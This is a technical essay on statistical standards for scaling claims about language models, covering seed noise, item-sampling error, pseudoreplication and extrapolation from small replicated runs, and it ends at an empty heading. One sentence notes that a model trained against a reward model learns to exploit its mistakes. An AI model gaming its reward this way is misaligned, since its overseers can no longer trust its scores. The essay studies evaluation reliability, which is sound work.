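# Evidence standards for scaling claims when frontier training runs cannot be repeated

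## What a scaling claim asserts and what a single run leaves unknown

A scaling claim is a statement that some property of AI models changes in a regular way as model size, training data or training computation increases. The property can be a skill, such as arithmetic, or a behaviour that bears on safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Developers and outside researchers use such claims to predict what the next, larger model will do. But developers train their largest models only once, so nobody can directly observe how much the results would vary if the same run were repeated. This makes it hard to tell how much of an apparent trend is due to chance.

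### The parts of a training run

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A model's size is the number of weights it has, so a 1B model has a billion. A training run starts with random weights and feeds the model text in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would assign a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next.

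The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which would be zero for a model that gave probability 1 to every correct token. A downstream score is something else: a result on a task or a behaviour test, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each, most of them a thousand training steps apart.

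The recipe is everything the developer chooses about training: the architecture, the data, the schedule and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight update). The seed determines the random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. A replicate is another run of the same recipe at the same size with a different seed. Two runs with the same seed can still produce slightly different models, because parallel hardware does not always do arithmetic in the same order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1B run twice from its original seed on their own machines. After identical safety training, the new models' refusal patterns were barely more similar to the original's than the pattern of a run with a different seed was.

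The target run is the single large training run that a claim or forecast is about. To predict its outcome, developers often train a model ladder, a series of increasingly large models made with the same recipe, and fit a trend to the results. If they fix and publish their prediction before anyone can know the outcome, it is a preregistered forecast.

### Why the largest runs happen once

Cost is the obvious reason training runs are not repeated, even well below today's frontier. The Pythia family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Training one model of each size took 136,070 A100 GPU-hours, including 72,300 for the 12B model. Biderman and colleagues considered training the suite with 25 different seeds, estimated the cost at about $10 million, and decided that training one copy of each model was a better use of their money. They also trained a second suite on the same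 data with near-duplicates removed, but those models are not replicates because changing the data changed the recipe.

At the largest companies the sums are much larger, but final training runs account for only a minority of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development computing in 2024, of which roughly 500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Much of the remainder pays for experiments at smaller scales. On these figures, OpenAI could have done each of these final runs twice by cutting its other research computing by about a ninth, but doing each ten times would have used the whole budget. The claim that frontier models can only be trained once therefore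 partly reflects how companies choose to spend their computing budgets.

Researchers with much smaller models make the same choice. *SPICE* (2026), a study of how to spread training over many machines, used models of 134 and 551 million parameters and a single seed for each configuration. The stated reason was that tuning hyperparameters was a better use of the computing budget.

### Three claims that sound alike

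The Pythia evaluations include the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The 410M model scored 0.567, the 1B model and four other sizes scored 0.365, and the 12B model scored 0.548. From these scores, someone might claim that this 410M model gets 57% of the questions right. They might instead claim that the Pythia recipe at 410M parameters tends to produce models that do about that well, or that this tendency changes with size, so that performance falls between 410M and 1B and recovers by 12B.

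These statements need different evidence. For the first, testing the model in hand is enough. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release refuses harmful requests can test that model, and training a replicate would add nothing. The statement about the recipe is about a whole population of models, most of which nobody has trained, and the 410M model is a single draw from that population. The statement about size compares several such populations. If 410M replicates typically landed anywhere between 0.36 and 0.60, the drop at 1B would not be evidence of an effect of size.

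Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, were early to distinguish a trained model, the "artifact", from the "procedure" that made it. They observed that thousands of papers had studied BERT, a widely used Google language model, mostly through a few released checkpoints. Conclusions from such work hold for the artifact but may not hold for the procedure. To study the procedure, the team trained 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds.

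"Among these eight models, the 410M one scores highest" is a description and needs no replicates. It becomes a scaling claim when someone uses it to predict how a model outside the eight will perform, and this shift is easy to miss.

The phrase "tends to produce" can also refer to either an average or a failure rate. Averages sometimes mislead. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a recipe for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrow task, in which most runs score about 0.97 but about one in five falls below the required bar, some of them close to chance. The mean lies between the two groups, where hardly any run ends up. A failure-rate claim is that a run of the recipe misses the bar with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This form is often more useful for safety, but a single success is weak support for it. If the true failure rate is one in five, a developer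 who trains once will still get a run that meets the bar four times out of five.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Item-sampling error arises because a test contains only a finite sample of the possible questions. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, its score on $N$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, where a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Language models also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging over attempts removes that variation but not the error from the choice of questions. Wang points out that scoring more checkpoints or seeds on the same test doesn't remove this error either, because they are all scored on the same questions.

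Checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of a score across the last few checkpoints of one run. Scores fluctuate as the weights change, so the published number depends partly on when the developer stops training.

Seed noise is the standard deviation of a score across replicate training runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of noise in language-model tests, averages each run's score over its final checkpoints before computing the spread between runs, to keep variation between checkpoints out of the measurement. The paper treats varying the seed as too expensive for large models.

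The effects of a training recipe and random error can be mistaken for each other. The 410M model that Biderman and colleagues trained on data without near-duplicates scored 0.471 on the Winograd test, ten points below its counterpart trained with them included. The gap may have come from the change in data, chance variation in either run, or the limited number of questions. Training many models makes it possible to separate such causes. Across 150 models with 1B parameters each, Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the average rate of failed refusals to the data recipe, 32% to the main training run within a recipe, and 19% to the seed of the later safety training, though all three estimates had wide margins of error.

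A simple model shows how the random parts combine. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ replicates, scores $K$ checkpoints of each on the same $N$ questions, and averages everything. If the contributions are independent, the variance of that average around the recipe's true mean is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{checkpoint}}^2}{RK} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N},$$

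where $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ is the variance of the score from one question to the next. Going from a hundred questions to ten thousand cuts the item-sampling error of a model that is right half the time from 5 points to half a point. It does nothing to the first term, and with one run that term stays at its full size.

This is why thousands of test questions put to one model are still a sample of one training run. Counting them as more than one is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. Hurlbert's definition, quoted in *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, includes experiments in which "treatments are not replicated (though samples may be)". *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* warns that pseudoreplication inflates the apparent evidence for a claim. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026)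 describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error, and comments, "You have one experimental unit, observed a million times." The remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and compute the statistics across runs. With a single run, the sample variance cannot be computed, because its formula divides by $n-1$, which is zero. One run therefore gives an estimate of the recipe's average, but no indication of how far off that estimate might be.

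Biderman and colleagues report Winograd scores of 0.567 ± 0.049 for the 410M model and 0.365 ± 0.047 for the 1B model, where the margins reflect item-sampling error. The gap is about three times its own standard error, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain it. The margins can't show whether the gap comes from model size or the luck of a single run.

### The effect an ideal experiment would measure

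König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put questions of this kind in the language of cause and effect. Take a recipe $\psi$, a change $a$ to it, which they call a treatment, and an outcome $y$ such as the loss or a downstream score. The recipe-specific treatment effect is the difference between two expected outcomes, one with the change and one without:

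$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi].$$

The ideal experiment would train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages. König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe, but Sellam and colleagues leave it out and define a procedure's performance as its average over seeds. Under that definition, the expected performance with or without the change is an average over the replicates that could have been trained.

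A scaling claim fits the definition if the treatment is an increase in size. Suppose seed noise has the same standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, at two sizes. With $R$ runs at each size, seed noise alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}\sqrt{2/R}$. With one run at each size, the difference must exceed about $2.8\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ to pass the usual 5% test. Applying that rule to a frontier model requires a value of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ from a source other than replicates of the target run.

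An estimate of $\tau$ can be wrong for reasons other than noise. König and colleagues adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences to compare research strategies. An estimate from a finite, noisy sample has statistical validity if it reliably reflects the true quantity. A trend line through one run at each of five sizes lacks statistical validity if ordinary seed noise could have produced the slope. Replicates address this problem, but by themselves they don't address the other three kinds of validity.

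Internal validity concerns whether a reliable association reflects a causal effect. Suppose the larger models on a public leaderboard score higher on a test, but are also newer. Developers have increasingly tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks, so the higher scores may come from the data rather than from model size.

An effect can be real in the training recipe that was tested and still not hold in the recipe of interest, which is a failure of external validity. If a change in the training data makes a 1B model refuse more harmful requests, the effect on a 90B model might be the same, smaller, or absent. According to König and colleagues, no number of experiments on small models can settle this, so someone has to check at a larger scale.

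Construct validity is whether an experiment tests the treatment and measures the outcome that the question was about. Researchers often measure loss instead of task performance because loss takes little computation and falls smoothly with model size. A clean loss curve across a ladder of models is good evidence about loss, but how often the models refuse harmful requests is a different outcome. A scaling claim about refusals needs refusals measured at several model sizes, or a demonstrated link between refusals and loss.

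## Repeated training of small models

The most direct way to measure how much chance affects a training run is to repeat it with a new seed. Several groups have done this for models of up to a few billion parameters, where repetition is affordable. Their results are the main direct evidence on $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the seed noise that a difference between single runs must exceed to be meaningful.

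### The runs

The early landmark is the set of 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues released in 2021, each trained for about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. BERT is small by present standards, at roughly 110 million parameters, and it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reported the same design on a newer and much larger model, with ten 7B runs on the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues returned to the Pythia recipe and trained nine new seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of ten per size with the originals.

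Three other groups were studying something else and trained replicates as a check. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared architectures and wanted to know which differences between 1.3B models were real. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tuned a European open-model project's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and batch size, which sets how much text goes into each update.

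| Study | Model size | Runs | Training text | What the seed changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | about 110M | 25 | books and English Wikipedia, two million steps | starting weights and data order |
| *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* | 7B | 10 | 210 billion tokens | starting weights only |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 at each size | 300 billion tokens | starting weights and data order |
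| Allen-Zhu | 1.3B | 8 | 100 billion tokens | both together, and starting weights alone |
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 5 per condition | 200 million tokens, read 16 times | both together, and each alone |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M | 5 | 6 billion tokens | starting weights and data order |

### Loss barely moves

Across the five 300M runs in which Kim and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the data order, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Whether that is small depends on the effect someone hopes to detect. The same team fitted a curve to the loss of models with $N$ billion parameters, all trained on the same 200 million tokens:

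$$\hat{L}(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43.$$

On this curve, going from 300M to 600M lowers the loss by about 0.09, roughly ten times the seed noise. The 2.8-deviation threshold for comparing two single runs is 0.023 here, so one pair of runs is enough to see that the larger model has the lower loss. The fitted curve is also fairly steady, since the limit that the loss approaches for very large models moved by at most 0.02 when the team repeated the fit with three different seeds.

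Ajroldi and colleagues found an even smaller spread, 0.00267, in their five 50M runs. They also calculated that measuring the loss on a finite held-out set of 204,800 sequences contributed a standard deviation of only 0.00063 to the raw variation. Nearly all the uncertainty came from the seed, so a larger held-out set would have barely reduced it.

These figures applied to the best learning rate and batch size. At higher learning rates or smaller batches, seed noise in the 50M model was up to three times larger, probably because both settings make individual updates more erratic, which drives two runs further apart. Seed noise therefore depends on hyperparameters as well as model size, and a figure measured for one 50M model may not hold for another trained with a higher learning rate or smaller batches.

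Luck can also affect which recipe a developer picks. Ajroldi and colleagues repeated their search for the best settings with four seeds. The best learning rate was the same each time, but the best batch size was 32 for two seeds and 64 for the other two. Fitting a smooth surface to all the measurements and taking its lowest point reduced the standard deviation of the chosen batch size from 18 to below 7.

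The variation between runs seems to depend little on which part of the seed changes. Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two sources acted independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. Any small disturbance early in training may send a run down a different path, after which further disturbances add little. Allen-Zhu similarly found that task scores still varied widely when the data order was fixed. So the ten 7B runs, which varied only the starting weights, probably capture most of the seed noise in their recipe.

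### Task scores and individual answers

The eight 1.3B runs look much less consistent on some tasks. Allen-Zhu reports that scores varied across seeds by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The variation reached 8 points on SWDE and 9 on FDA, which both require the model to write out a fact found in a document. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, was relatively stable, and so was perplexity, which is the loss on another scale.

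These swings are not standard deviations, but they can be roughly converted if they are the gaps between the best and worst of eight runs and the scores follow a normal distribution. The range of eight normal draws averages about 2.85 standard deviations, so the 9-point swing corresponds to seed noise of about 3.2 points and the 4-point swing to about 1.4. Allen-Zhu's rule of thumb, that only differences larger than the swings count, is nearly the same as the 2.8-deviation rule for two single runs. By either standard, a researcher who trains two 1.3B models once each and finds a 2-point gain on LAMBADA has little evidence that one model is better.

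A stable loss may also fail to measure the ability of interest. Allen-Zhu points out that some architectures reach a low perplexity early in training by memorising quickly but still do badly at complex reasoning.

van der Wal and colleagues give a more reassuring picture of average scores. For a given size, accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed, and larger models beat smaller ones wherever any of them did better than guessing. On four of the eight tasks, none did. One of the four was the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which the released Pythia models' scores fell sharply between 410M and 1B. That drop is hard to read as a loss of skill when 410M models trained this way have no measurable skill at the task to lose.

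Consistent averages can hide a good deal of disagreement. The team compared the answers of each run with those of the original run of the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was only about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, where $p_e$ is 0.25, this means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Kappa was higher after a thousand steps, at about 0.7, probably because the models all began by choosing the same wrong default answers.

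Models that disagree this often can still have nearly equal scores, because the disagreements mostly cancel. Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, and on 500 of them the seed determines whether the model is right, with independent 50% odds on each. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.25} \approx 11$, or about 0.6 percentage points. Two runs would differ in correctness on about 250 questions but would usually score within a point or two of each other. Researchers can ignore these differences when estimating an average score, but not when predicting whether the next model will answer a particular dangerous request.

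### Two runs that went wrong

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues classed a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, using the four tasks on which every size beat guessing. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both were among the ten 410M runs (seeds 3 and 4). They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

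The two-deviation rule can miss failed runs when there are so few runs. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly on a task, they inflate the standard deviation so much that neither lies more than two deviations from the mean. The loss spikes are a useful second sign that something went wrong, because they don't depend on this rule.

The weights of the two runs also showed that they were unusual. The team summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then tracked each run with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts a sequence into a small number of states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers departed from the usual sequence long before their scores looked bad. This was of limited use as an early warning because a reliable prediction of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training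 steps, by which time a developer has paid for most of the run.

With two failures in ten runs, the exact 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 3% to 56%. A developer training a 410M model by this recipe would learn from these runs that spikes happen, but very little about how often.

### Varying models and poor tests

So far, the loss looks stable while some scores and many individual answers vary. One explanation is underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training data equally well, as measured by the loss, and the seed determines which one the developer gets. D'Amour and colleagues argued this in 2020 in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. According to Sellam and colleagues, the paper found substantial differences between models of the same architecture on "stress tests", which use cases unlike a model's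 ordinary test questions.

If underspecification is the explanation, seeds should agree on outcomes that training rewards and differ on those it leaves open. The MultiBERTs offer a good comparison because they were evaluated on Winogender, which measures both kinds of outcome. It consists of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations, in which a system has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across the 25 pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but gender bias varied widely. Bias is measured as the correlation, across the 60 occupations, between how strongly the system associates a job with one gender and the actual share of women and men in that job in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a study that trained only one BERT could have reported almost no stereotyping or a great deal of it.

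Replicates with nearly the same loss also appear to have learned different things. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several 300M runs that differed only in their seeds. Combining three runs this way gave a loss below 3.43, the value the fitted curve gives for a single model of unlimited size. Averaging would not have lowered the loss if the three runs had learned the same things.

But a poor test can make stable models look variable. van der Wal and colleagues also found a large spread between seeds on measures of gender bias, and they suspect the tests, which may have too few items or badly written ones, more than any real difference in bias between the models. The reasoning can be put in a formula. Let $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ be the spread between replicates that would remain on an endless test, and let $\sigma_{\text{flip}}^2$ be the variance from answers that flip between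 seeds on individual questions for no systematic reason. On a test of $N$ questions, the variance that a researcher sees between replicates is about

$$\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{flip}}^2}{N}.$$

In the earlier example, where the seed determined a quarter of the answers, the second term alone gave a spread of 0.6 points on 2,000 questions. On a test of 60 questions, the same models would show a spread of 3.2 points, only because the test is shorter. A refusal test with a few dozen prompts has the same weakness.

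The BERT result is a correlation over 60 occupations, which is a small test. Sellam and colleagues trained five pronoun-resolving systems on top of each BERT and found that much of the variation came from the pretraining seed, not just from the added systems. That is evidence that the BERTs differ, but all of them were tested on the same 60 occupations, so we can't tell how far the differences would carry over to other occupations.

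The team's statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, accounts for the choice of occupations. It randomly draws seeds from those available, with repeats allowed, does the same for the test items, and recomputes the result. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the result depends on the seeds and how much on the items.

One use of it was to compare two ways of reducing bias with sentences whose gendered pronouns had been swapped. Training from scratch on the altered text gave a bias correlation 0.064 lower than adding a short extra phase of training to an existing BERT. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when the team resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when it resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when it resampled both. With 25 seeds, the short list of occupations added more uncertainty than the choice of seeds. But the p-value of 0.053 was still too optimistic, because it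 ignored how much the result could vary with a different set of seeds.

A paired comparison worked much better. The team compared each of the 25 BERTs before and after the short extra phase, which largely cancelled whatever made a particular seed unusually biased. Bias fell by 0.162 on average, with a p-value of 0.001 after resampling both seeds and occupations. Pairing works for changes made to a finished model, but not for most scaling claims, because models of different sizes cannot come from the same run.

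Splitting the test items in half and scoring every replicate on each half helps to distinguish real differences between models from the effects of a poor test. If the models differ, the seeds that look most biased on one half should also look most biased on the other. If the spread comes from chance variation in individual answers, the two rankings will be only weakly related. Without such a check, the range from 0.1 to 0.7 probably overstates how much the BERTs differ, though the contrast with their steady accuracy is in the direction that underspecification predicts.

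### How much a few seeds can tell

Most of these studies have between five and ten runs in a group, and a standard deviation estimated from so few runs is itself very uncertain. The usual way to express this assumes that scores across replicates follow a normal distribution. If $n$ independent runs have a sample standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the true value $\sigma$ is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

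where the two $\chi^2$ values are the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom lie.

A developer may care more about where one further run of the same recipe, at the same size, will land. With a mean of $\bar{x}$ over the existing runs, the 95% prediction interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975}\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}},$$

where $t_{0.975}$ comes from Student's t distribution, again with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The table gives both intervals, using an estimated deviation of 2 points for the second.

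| Runs | 95% interval for the true deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | 95% prediction interval for one further run, if the estimate is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ± 9.9 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ± 6.1 points |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.0 | ± 5.0 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ± 4.7 points |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.4 | ± 4.2 points |

If the developer knew that the true mean was $\bar{x}$ and the true deviation was exactly 2 points, the prediction interval would be ± 3.9 points. Estimating both from five runs makes the interval more than 50% wider. Three runs can show that a score varies, but they are close to useless for estimating how much, because they leave the true deviation uncertain by a factor of twelve. Going from five runs to ten considerably lowers the upper limit on the true deviation, which is the limit that matters to someone worried about an unlucky result.

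Several findings above therefore look weaker. The estimate of 0.00267 from the five 50M runs is compatible with a true seed noise anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0077, and the range for the 300M runs is 0.0049 to 0.024. Five runs per condition are too few to distinguish 0.0072 from 0.0076 or 0.0082, so the observation that starting weights and data order each produce nearly the full spread is suggestive at best. The threefold rise in noise at high learning rates and small batches is also uncertain, because with five seeds at each of two settings, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The direction makes sense, since noisier updates should produce more varied models, but the size of the effect is poorly known.

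Despite this uncertainty, loss is stable enough to show an effect of size. Even if the true seed noise of the 300M recipe were 0.024, the top of its range, the drop of 0.09 from 300M to 600M would still exceed 2.8 standard deviations, provided the noise was similar at both sizes. Task scores have a smaller margin. A standard deviation of 1.4 points on LAMBADA, estimated from eight runs, could mean a true value of 2.8, in which case two single runs would have to differ by almost 8 points to show an effect of size.

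All these intervals assume that results are normally distributed, and the interval for the standard deviation is especially sensitive to that assumption. The 410M Pythia runs produced eight ordinary results and two bad ones, and a single standard deviation describes neither group well. The assumption fits even worse when a recipe's results form two separate peaks. Small samples also tend to miss rare failures. If one run in five goes wrong, a study with five seeds has about a one-in-three chance of containing no bad run, and a study with ten seeds still has an 11% chance. A researcher who saw no bad runs would report a small standard deviation and a narrow prediction interval, but the next run would have a one-in-five chance of falling far outside that interval.

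## Estimating a large model's seed noise from small models

A laboratory that can afford only one run of its largest model can still afford ten runs of a 100M model, and perhaps of a 1B model. If seed noise changes with model size in a regular way, the laboratory could use those small runs to estimate $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ for the target run. The assumption of regular change is itself a scaling claim, about the spread of results instead of their average, and it is harder to check than most scaling claims.

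### The procedure and its assumptions

The estimate takes five steps, and each one needs an assumption.

1. Train several replicates at each of several small sizes. This assumes that the small runs follow the target's recipe in everything but scale. Seed noise also depends on learning rate and batch size, so badly tuned small models give a misleading starting point.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the score at each size. This assumes that a single standard deviation describes the runs well.
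3. Fit a trend, for instance the power law $\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m) = c\,m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of weights. This assumes that the noise follows a smooth curve.
4. Extend the curve to the target's size, $m_*$. This assumes that nothing between the largest replicated size and the target changes the trend.
5. Add the item-sampling error of the target's own test. This assumes that the $N$ questions are independent draws from the population of questions that matters.

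For a target that gives the answer of interest with probability $p$, the variance of its score around the recipe's true average is then roughly

$$c^2 m_*^{-2\beta} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

It is easy to count some of the noise twice here, because the term $p(1-p)/N$ already allows for the flipped answers that widen the raw spread between replicates. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a correction. If $s^2$ is the variance of the test score across replicates and $v_i$ is the variance across replicates of being right on question $i$, then

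$$\hat\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(s^2 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma_{\text{model}}^2$, the variance that would remain on an endless test. The correction can be large. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times, and its accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, of which only 0.033 remained after correction. With five or ten replicates the corrected estimate is much rougher, and it can even come out negative.

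Extending the curve to much larger models adds a lot of uncertainty, even if the power law is exactly right. Suppose a laboratory has ten runs at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14M to 410M, with normally distributed scores. If it fits a line to the logarithms of the five standard deviations and extends the line to 100B, the 95% interval for the predicted seed noise extends by a factor of nearly four in either direction. A prediction of 1 point would have an interval from 0.26 to 3.9 points. With five runs per size, the factor is about nine.

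The small runs also cannot show that the power law continues at larger sizes, which is the problem of external validity that König and colleagues describe. One larger run is a useful check on a trend in the average score, but checking a trend in the noise takes several, and the laboratory was trying to avoid paying for those. The best available substitute is to hold back the largest size that the laboratory can afford to repeat, predict its noise from the smaller sizes, and compare the prediction with the measured noise. The extrapolation from that size, say 7B, to the target would still be untested.

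### Whether noise falls as models grow

No one appears to have published direct measurements of seed noise from repeated pretraining above 7B parameters. Below that size, the evidence comes from different recipes and tests, so joining the figures into one curve is risky.

*DataDecide* (2025) comes closest to providing the data the procedure needs. It has 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each. However, only the 1B models were trained to completion with all three seeds. At the other sizes, the second and third seeds stop after 25% of the planned computation, so the suite can show how noise varies with size early in training but not at the end.

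For loss, the evidence mostly suggests that seed noise declines as models grow. *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) trained BERT models on molecules, with five seeds per size. From the smallest model to the standard BERT size, the 95% interval around the mean validation loss shrank from ±0.0053 to ±0.0011. This nearly fivefold fall is too large to be explained by having only five runs per size. But the loss also fell, from 0.470 to 0.136, so the interval shrank only from 1.1% of the loss to 0.8%. The study also excluded a diverged run from its calculations, which makes the training recipe look more stable than it is.

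Some theory supports a decline in seed noise as models grow. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) report in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* that the variance in a network's output due to its starting weights is inversely proportional to its width, the number of units in each layer. If depth stays fixed, the number of weights $m$ grows roughly with the square of the width, so the standard deviation would fall as $m^{-1/4}$. Going from 410M to 100B weights would then cut the noise by a factor of about four, which is no bigger than the uncertainty in extending the line.

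This is weaker support than it looks, because it concerns a network's raw outputs under one way of adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to width. Vyas and colleagues also found that narrow networks diverged from wide ones as training went on in harder tasks, including language modelling. Averaging many narrow networks removed the variance but still gave a worse loss than a single wide network. So small replicates can differ from a large model in typical behaviour as well as in spread.

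Seed noise in task scores does not clearly decline as models get larger. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can push it towards answers people prefer. They pretrained Google's T5 model with five seeds at each of three sizes, then turned each copy into a reward model five times. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation of the 25 reward models at each size, for three kinds of judgement.

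| Size | Quality of summaries | Helpfulness in dialogue | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The spread rises with model size for summaries but shows no consistent trend for the other two. A power law fitted to the first column and one fitted to the third would give opposite predictions for a larger model.

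The reward models also disagreed more than one would expect from their similar accuracies. When Eisenstein and colleagues had them choose the best of 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at every size. Reward models with a different pretraining seed from the one that chose an answer also rated it lower than reward models with the same seed did, and this gap did not disappear with scale. This is some of the most relevant evidence for safety, because a language model trained against a reward model learns to exploit that reward model's particular mistakes.

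Differences between seeds seem to be larger on unfamiliar test material in other systems too. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After correcting for the finite size of the tests, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A trend measured on text like the training data may therefore be of little use for estimating the noise on a test of unusual, harmful requests.

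Jordan also found a case where the larger model was much noisier. Across 1,000 repeats of fine-tuning on a paraphrase-recognition task, BERT-base had a corrected standard deviation of 0.21 points and BERT-large had 2.08. Fine-tuning BERT-large is known to be unstable, and earlier work suggested that a gentler learning-rate schedule helps, so the difference may come more from the training recipe than from size. Even so, a laboratory that used BERT-base's noise as its estimate for BERT-large would have been too low by a factor of about ten.

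Failed runs might also become more common with size. Both outliers that van der Wal and colleagues found were at 410M, the largest of their five sizes. If two failures were distributed at random among the fifty runs, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, and both would be at the same size, whichever it was, about 18% of the time. The two outliers are a reason to look for more such failures, but they are poor evidence of a trend.

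Seed noise varies a lot between tests, even at one model size. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3B model had average downstream scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The same runs were 1.6 points apart on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Wang found that pairs of training seeds differed more than item-sampling error alone would predict on NQ, a set of factual questions, and less than it would predict on HellaSwag. Seed noise therefore has to be estimated separately for each test, and an average over many tests will usually vary less between seeds than the one test that a safety claim depends on.

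Given this record, it is optimistic to assume that the noise in a task score keeps falling beyond the measured model sizes. Holding the noise constant at its value for the largest replicated size is a more careful default, but this is also an assumption.

### Agreement on the next word

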